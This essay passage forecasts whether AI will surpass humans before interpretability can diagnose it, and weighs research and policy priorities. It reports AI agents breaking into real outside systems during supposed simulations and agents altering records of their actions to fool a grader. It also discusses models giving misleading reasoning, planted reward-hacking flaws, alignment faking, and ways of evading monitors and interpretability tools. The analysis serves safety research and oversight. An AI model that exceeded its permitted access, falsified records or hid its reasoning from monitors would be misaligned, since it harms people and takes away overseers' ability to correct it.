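Later surveys have not filled the gap. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in 2024. They deliberately did not ask for predictions because they think predictions hide the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' opinions. When they asked researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, 3.8% of answers were about its "black box" nature. This figure measures concern, and a researcher who expects models to stay opaque may still worry more about misuse. The Forecasting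 Research Institute surveys its panel every month, but the recent topics it listed in June 2026 were robotics, economics, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development.

One reason for the shortage is that it's hard to write a question about understanding that will have a definite answer. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) lists many possible questions and warns that some look like forecasting questions but can't be resolved. Even abilities can be hard to date. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the forecasts in an earlier survey, calls it "hard and subjective" to decide exactly when AI first achieved something, even though those forecasts were about fairly concrete tasks, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur.

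Prediction markets have the same problem. In Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, people bet play money on whether anyone will find, inside a language model, a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France doesn't count, because programmers could already represent such facts. The market has attracted 789 traders, who at one point put the chance at 26%. Yudkowsky will decide the answer, and he sold his shares to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest.

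A single pattern is enough for this market to resolve yes, but it has to be new to science. One Manifold trader objected that the answer could be no even if people completely understood how language models work. The same trader, then the biggest bettor on yes, expected rapid progress because hardly anyone had yet tried to understand models this way. But he did not think that progress would necessarily make interpretability good enough in time, which he considered a much higher bar.

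Smaller markets say even less about timing:

- Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33%, with eight traders. The title asks how much of the model people understand now. As a Manifold commenter pointed out, though, the rules settle the market only when researchers agree that they understand GPT-2 fully. The 33% could therefore be a share or a probability.
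- Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) has already paid out, at 14%. Neel Nanda had published the list of problems in December 2022. Despite its title, the market counted the problems that anyone had recorded work on, not those that anyone had solved. The number rose from 12 in July 2023 to about 28 by January 2025.
- Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* has a median forecast of about 7,000 papers for 2021 to 2026. That measures effort, and a field can publish thousands of papers without answering its main question.

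A few people have made forecasts, and they disagree widely. Goodfire's Eric Ho predicts that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Amodei is betting that diagnostic understanding will arrive between 2030 and 2035. Nanda has given the most direct judgement on whether ability or understanding will come first. According to a summary by Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI.

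### An illustrative calculation

These forecasts are too few and too different to average, but they can serve as rough inputs to a calculation that shows how much the answer depends on each assumption. **All the percentages below are illustrative.**

The calculation starts in December 2026 and treats each waiting time as *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal wait can't be negative but can be very long. For ability, the spread of the logarithm is 0.8, which gives about a two-in-three chance that the true wait is between the median divided by 2.2 and the median multiplied by 2.2. For understanding, the spread is 0.6 and the factor is 1.8.

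The calculation uses two medians for ability. One is 3 years, close to what the leaders of Google DeepMind expect, and the other is 22 years, close to the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median for diagnostic understanding is 6 years, which gives late 2032, around the middle of Amodei's range. The median of 20 years for complete understanding is a guess, based only on the fact that it looks much harder. Ho would choose a far smaller number.

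Let *A* be the median wait for ability and *U* the median wait for understanding. Ability comes first if the logarithm of its wait is the smaller of the two. The difference between the two logarithms also follows a bell curve, so

P(ability first) = Φ( ln(U/A) / s )

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The spread of the difference is *s*. If the dates are independent, s = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. With medians of 3 and 6 years, ln(6/3) is 0.69, and 76% of the bell curve lies below 0.69.

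| Median wait for ability | Chance that ability comes before diagnostic understanding (median 6 years) | Chance that ability comes before complete understanding (median 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 76% | 97% |
| 10 years | 30% | 76% |
| 22 years | 10% | 46% |

The chance that ability comes first depends heavily on the median forecast for ability, and the forecasts near 22 years are for a much stricter milestone than those near 3 years. The table includes a 10-year median because surpassing professionals on most cognitive axes is probably harder than matching typical people but easier than beating the best in every occupation. At that median, diagnostic understanding is more likely than not to arrive before ability does, but complete understanding probably will not.

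People who can't choose between the rows can average them. Equal weight on the medians of 3 and 22 years gives a 43% chance that ability comes before diagnostic understanding and a 72% chance that it comes before complete understanding. The first figure exceeds 50% only if the 3-year median gets more than about 61% of the weight.

The spreads also affect the result, though less than the medians do. If both were twice as wide, the 76% would fall to 64% and the 10% would rise to 26%, because greater uncertainty about the dates moves every probability towards 50%. The wider spreads may be more realistic, given how badly researchers misjudged mathematics.

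With a median of 3 years for ability and 6 for understanding, the same formula gives an even chance that understanding takes at least twice as long as ability. If it did take that long, and AI surpassed people in 2030, people couldn't detect most of its serious problems until about 2033 or later.

### When the same causes move both dates

The two dates are probably related, although the table assumes they are independent. AI that speeds up research could bring both dates forward, and a recession or a chip shortage could delay both.

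Such shared causes make the order more predictable, because only causes that affect one date more than the other can change it. In the formula, a correlation of *ρ* between the logarithms of the two waits changes the spread to

s = √(0.8² + 0.6² − 2ρ × 0.8 × 0.6)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces *s* from 1 to 0.72, which moves each answer further from 50%. The dates could also be negatively correlated, which would make the order less predictable. This could happen if the two kinds of research competed for the same people and chips.

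| Medians (ability, understanding) | Correlation −0.5 | Independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 years | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| 22 and 6 years | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 and 20 years | 94% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 22 and 20 years | 47% | 46% | 45% |

A positive correlation therefore makes the more likely order even more likely. This gives people who expect ability to come soon less reason to hope that AI's general help with research will change the order. Extra help for interpretability alone would change the ratio of the medians rather than the correlation.

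### If understanding needs superhuman AI

Some people expect that nobody will understand frontier models until AI does most of the research. In the extreme version, people can't understand AI until AI researchers exist that are better than humans at most kinds of thinking. The wait for understanding is then

wait for understanding = wait for ability + lag

where the lag is always greater than zero. Ability comes first by construction, so the chance is 100% whatever the medians are. Only the length of the lag is uncertain.

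In this case, faster progress in AI would bring understanding sooner, but still after ability. If AI surpassed humans in three years and understanding followed a year later, people would understand AI in about 2030, two years earlier than the 6-year median. They would still spend a year with AI that surpasses them and that they don't understand.

The lag between AI surpassing people and our understanding how it works could be short if AI does the remaining research quickly. Suppose that when AI surpasses people, six years of research remain at today's speed, and that superhuman AI does all of it ten times faster. The lag is then about seven months. But some of the work may not speed up, such as waiting for large experiments to run or for people to check the results. If that accounts for two of the six years, the lag is two years plus a tenth of the other four, or 2.4 years, and even a faster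 AI could not reduce it below two years.

The lag also depends on which model people are trying to understand. One Manifold trader thought that by the late 2020s, later models might help people decode something meaningful in the models that existed when the trader wrote, while people still couldn't understand the later models. If developers keep building better models during the lag, people might only ever understand the previous generation.

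The extreme version may be too strong, though. Interpretability research mostly requires programming, mathematics and good experimental design. AI could become superhuman at those while people were still better at, say, long unsupervised projects and learning on the job. Suppose AI became a superhuman interpretability researcher in 2029 but did not surpass people in most cognitive abilities until 2032. Understanding would come first if the remaining research took less than three years. AI is already very strong at mathematics and programming, but the agents that Khan and colleagues tested were much worse at testing explanations than at proposing them. If good experimental judgement is one of the last abilities AI acquires, the extreme version will be close to the truth.

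### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that ability and understanding each arrive on a single date, but both will probably arrive gradually. People who agree on when each stage will happen can therefore disagree about which comes first, because they set different thresholds. Suppose AI surpasses professionals on six of ten axes in 2030 and on nine in 2040, and that interpretability tools can detect half of a model's serious problems in 2029 and 90% in 2035. Ability comes first if "most" means six axes and understanding means detecting 90% of problems. Understanding comes first if "most" means nine axes, or if detecting half of the problems is enough.

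The formula also assumes that both events eventually happen. Barez and colleagues note that some people consider complete understanding impractical or even counterproductive as a goal. If there is a 30% chance that nobody ever achieves it, the 46% in the table becomes 62%, because ability counts as coming first in those cases. Allowing for the chance that AI never surpasses people would lower the number. AI may also have already passed a low enough standard. If GPT-6 Astra has surpassed typical adults in most kinds of thinking, then ability has already come first by that standard.

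The calculation assumes that once people understand AI, they will go on understanding it, but they could lose that understanding. Researchers developed most of today's interpretability methods for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Barez and colleagues think that some of these methods may carry over to other designs while others may not. A company that switched to a new design could set interpretability back by years without slowing its own progress. Barez and colleagues also warn of an "interpretability arms race with no clear endpoint", in which better tools create pressure for models to become harder to inspect.

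One such change could come soon. Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which gives people something to read even if it doesn't always match what happens inside. In Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, a small market with 22 traders, the traders put the chance at 70% that by the end of 2030 developers will train a leading model to think in a form that people can't follow. This would remove a source of evidence that the calculation assumes will remain available.

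Finally, the formula takes both dates as given, but governments and companies can change them. If a deliberate slowdown moved the median for ability from three years to five and changed nothing else, the chance that ability comes before diagnostic understanding would fall from 76% to 57%. In 2025, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China. He thought that using some of that lead to work on interpretability could determine whether an "AI MRI" works by the time AI becomes transformative.

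Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to build scenarios to prepare for, rather than treating the forecasts as point estimates. They also point out that decision-makers learn little from a probability alone about whether their actions would change it. A forecast of whether ability comes before understanding would therefore be more useful if it gave two probabilities, one if AI development continues at its current speed and one if it slows down.

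## What this means for interpretability and oversight work

People who fund research or oversee AI have to decide what to do without knowing which will come first, AI that surpasses people or an understanding of how AI works. Many of them reason that AI may surpass people before people can diagnose its problems, and that AI nobody understands may act against its makers' wishes. They conclude that it is worth putting more effort into understanding AI, or into protecting people from AI they don't understand.

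### From timing to priorities

The argument works even if ability probably won't come first. In the illustrative calculation, ability with a median wait of 22 years still had a 10% chance of arriving before diagnostic understanding. That is enough to justify precautions, since people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely.

AI has also acted against its makers' wishes, in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether such behaviour could become catastrophic is less clear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned, but that he was very worried about later ones. Companies can make money by training AI on long tasks such as running a business, and these tasks reward gathering resources and influence. An agent that developed long-term goals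 of its own would have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers wouldn't change those goals. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. That estimate is one researcher's judgement, and this kind of training had barely begun when he wrote the essay.

When developers don't understand how a model works, it is harder for them to predict where it will misbehave, or to tell whether further training has removed a fault or only hidden it. Their lack of understanding doesn't cause the misbehavior.

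The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because more work on a serious problem may not help. The work has to succeed, finish in time, and lead someone to act. According to the University of Oxford's summary of their survey, Barez and colleagues don't consider understanding alone a solution to AI safety. A developer who discovers that a model lies still has to find a fix and be willing to delay the model's release.

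### What looking inside has added so far

For its 2025 auditing exercise, Anthropic planted a flaw in an AI model for blue teams to find. The flaw was a habit of pleasing the reward model, an automated grader used in training. According to Hubinger's essay, the researchers first trained the AI model on invented documents describing AI systems with this habit. They then trained it to show some of the behaviours in the documents, and it picked up the others without further training.

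More than one team found the hidden flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools, but it is unclear from Amodei's account whether those teams would have failed without the tools. The exercise is therefore good evidence that people can find such a flaw, but weaker evidence that they need to look inside the model to do so.

Anthropic has since used such tools to study unplanned misbehavior in its models. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. For its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic relied on two tools to examine the models' internals. A *natural language autoencoder* turns a model's activations into a paragraph of English. The *template lens* tests for one word at a time. To test for "fake", for example, researchers would average the activations just before "fake" in a large collection of text,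 then measure how closely an activation from an incident resembles that average.

The autoencoder can make things up, and the template lens gives only a score for a single word, so Anthropic gave their results more weight when the two agreed. The results weakly suggested that Claude Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure that its surroundings were simulated than its written statements implied. Anthropic still trusted these tools less than the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting the latter.

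Anthropic's pre-release assessments now include interpretability evidence, but the company did not learn from them that its models were capable of misbehaviour as serious as in these incidents. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real, but it has since added one.

In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported Hubinger's warning that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He added that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. Ten months earlier, he had thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly.

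Hubinger expects methods that look inside a model to hold up better than behavioural tests. A more capable model can behave better when tested, but it's not clear that it will get better at not *thinking* about the test. His hope is reasonable, though Nanda has warned that a clever enough model might also learn to hide its thoughts from interpretability tools.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans accordingly. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully but now puts more emphasis on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar pragmatic shift a year earlier.

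### What models write about their own reasoning

Developers learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI has said its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have caught its agents' early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the system wasn't running at the time. So the incident is not evidence that this kind of monitoring fails.

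Anthropic's incidents are better evidence of the limits of relying on a model's written reasoning. In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account.

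One experiment gave strong evidence against that account. Anthropic took the evidence that Claude Mythos 5 had seen during its incident and showed it, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but not after it had committed to a plan.

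Anthropic also cut off the record of the incident at various points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. The model admitted they might 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so even a perfect lie detector might have missed the problem.

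Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event. It caught the other incidents but missed this one because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. But Anthropic ran all these tests in hindsight, so they are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of failure.

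Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good reason to develop monitors that read activations, even if they are less reliable than written reasoning for now.

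### Relying on AI to investigate AI

The OpenAI incident produced too much text for people to read in full. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Many ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about six weeks of full-time work to read one transcript of five million tokens.

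The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The agents doing the reading also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

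The records were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of some of their actions. Henry takes this as a warning about any monitor that reads what agents write. The details are a little more reassuring, because the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to change the record of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious alterations, though subtler ones would have been harder to find.

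Anthropic had trouble with AI-run searches too. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that turned out to include the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. Nobody could have searched nearly that many without AI.

Looking inside the models would have given investigators evidence that didn't depend on what the agents wrote, though they would still have needed AI to sort through billions of activations. Henry notes that the published investigations give no sign that anyone examined the main model's internals. The outside investigators could not run that model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

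### Speeding up understanding

In 2025, Amodei called for AI companies to put more resources into interpretability to help it catch up. He also wanted more academics to join the field, especially neuroscientists, since much of the work doesn't require enormous computing power. He supported laws that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. But he opposed requiring an "AI MRI" by law, because the methods were too new for anyone to know what such a law should require.

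Better access may help as much as more money. According to The Decoder, METR says outside investigators of an incident need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and interviews but not the main model. Companies could partly fix this by keeping every model involved in a serious incident available for study, which would probably cost little compared with training a model.

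AI can already do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods worked better than the researchers' and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

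These faults already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Nobody has a comparable test for faults that a model hides well. If AI is going to fix the measurable faults anyway, funders should put more of their money into finding ways to measure the hidden ones.

One objection to more interpretability research is that partial insight can create false confidence, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's risks. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and a scan detects such flaws 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan lowers the chance of a flaw to about 5%. If the developers wrongly believe that the scan detects 98% of flaws, they will think the chance is 0.5%. They might then put the model in charge of a power grid, which they would never have done without the scan. The remedy is to keep scanning but do more testing with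 planted flaws.

Another objection is that insight into models could speed up AI. Turing expected this, and a theory of learning already helps developers train models more cheaply. Suppose a discovery cuts the wait for diagnostic understanding from 6 years to 5, and the wait for ability from 3 years to 2.8. By the earlier formula, the chance that understanding comes first rises from 24% to 28%. If the wait for ability fell below 2.5 years, that chance would drop below 24%. Any cut in the wait for ability also leaves less time for every other safety measure. But so far, developers have made models stronger mostly without help from interpretability, so the objection is a better reason to be careful about particular projects than to stop funding the field.

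The money might also do more good elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut the field's resources, and Anthropic's four incidents give their position some support. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Isolating the tests would have been much cheaper than explaining the models, but it would not have revealed why the models misread the evidence, or whether they would do so again somewhere nobody had thought to isolate.

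### Oversight that doesn't depend on understanding

Without knowing how a model works, developers can still test what it does, limit what it can reach and let outsiders check their work. ARC is trying to calculate failure rates from a model's weights, which would give developers another option, but the method does not yet work on frontier models.

Behavioural tests remain useful for comparing models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models are probably an improvement, but in every harmful case they first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They could behave better or worse in a real system.

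Limits on what a model can do protect people even when tests have missed a problem. Hubinger calls this approach "control" and treats it as a second line of defence. It aims to get useful research out of a model even if the model would sabotage the work given the chance, though he expects this to work only up to some level of model ability. Models may be close to that level in computer security, since GPT-6 Astra has taken over a hardened network without human help. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent further incidents.

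Outside assessors can catch problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish, but their findings depend on the evidence they can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

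Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let assessors work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessment has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

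These arrangements make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but they help less when the model's own behavior conceals it. Assessors still need methods that work, which is one reason to include interpretability groups such as Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's reported talks with Goodfire also raise concerns about Goodfire's independence. OpenAI should disclose any deal between them alongside Goodfire's findings.

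### Slowing ability

A slowdown would give every other kind of safety work more time. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Public attention grew in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the heads of leading AI companies then drew more attention by calling for a slowdown.

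One reason for the concern is that AI is doing more of the work of building AI. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also told senators that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

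Amodei's November plan would require frontier companies to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

A 90-day wait is short, but it could add up over several generations of models. If AI will surpass people after six more generations, each taking six months, a 90-day wait before each one would stretch the total from three years to about four and a half. If the median time to diagnostic understanding is six years, the chance that AI surpasses people before we reach that understanding would fall from 76% to about 61%. The gain would be smaller if the wait also delayed interpretability research, which increasingly relies on the newest models.

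Regulators would need a way to tell whether companies were really slowing down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Outside evaluators would have to check these figures, because a company could make its progress look slower by counting the work differently.

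Congress has not yet required anything of the kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals as of 4 December, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
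- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to slow the growth of AI's abilities, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, only a year before AI would surpass people on a three-year forecast.

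Critics suspect that the companies' proposals are self-serving. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry controlling the rules meant to restrain it. The danger is real, because a company that spends billions on training can easily afford compliance costs that would ruin a smaller competitor. But Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier companies and would slow Anthropic too, and a rule may still be good even if it helps the company that proposed it.

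A bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress raised a different worry, that a company had asked for rules that were too weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Judging either worry means looking at who chooses the evaluators, who can stop a model and which existing protections would disappear.

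### If ability is 3 or 20 years away

A short timeline can make slow research less valuable even though it leaves more at stake. The benefit of a project is roughly

danger × chance of finishing in time × share of the danger removed

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if AI surpasses people in about three years, and 10% if it takes about 20 years and people have longer to prepare. A quick project, such as a better monitor, has a median wait of one year and would remove a tenth of the danger. A slow research programme has a median wait of ten years and would remove half. All these inputs are illustrative. The results below use the same spreads as the earlier calculation.

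| | Ability about 3 years away | Ability about 20 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the work | 20% | 10% |
| Quick project finishes in time | 86% | Over 99% |
| Reduction from the quick project | 1.7 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |
| Slow programme finishes in time | 11% | 76% |
| Reduction from the slow programme | 1.1 percentage points | 3.8 percentage points |

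With the shorter timeline, the danger is twice as high but the slow programme does less than a third as much good, so the quick project becomes the better choice.

If AI is about three years from surpassing humans, most new effort should go to measures that can work soon. These include monitors that read both activations and written reasoning, tests with planted flaws, secure environments, assessors with full access, and limits on what models control. Slowing AI progress is also more valuable, because an extra year or two would add a lot to the time left. Basic research should still get some money, since the forecast could be wrong and partial results can be useful.

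If AI that surpasses humans is about 20 years away, priorities shift towards a theory of learning, ARC's kind of estimation, new model designs that are easier to understand, and training a much larger generation of researchers. Monitors built for today's models will probably be obsolete long before then. Governments would have time to write laws, see how they work and revise them.

It makes sense for funders who don't know which timeline is right to fund both quick and slow projects. On the numbers in the table, the slow programme has the higher expected benefit unless the three-year timeline is more than about 82% likely, though different assumptions would change that threshold a lot. Returns also fall as a field gets more money, which is another reason to fund both.

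Some people would leave the slow research to future AI, which might finish ten years of work in one. Hubinger thinks AI should do as much of it as possible but sees several problems with waiting. People would need to trust the AI that did the research, and they may still have to do much of the work when the hardest problems arrive. They also can't judge the AI's results or give it useful feedback unless they have worked on those problems themselves. And if companies are racing, even an AI that does research very quickly may not have time to finish.
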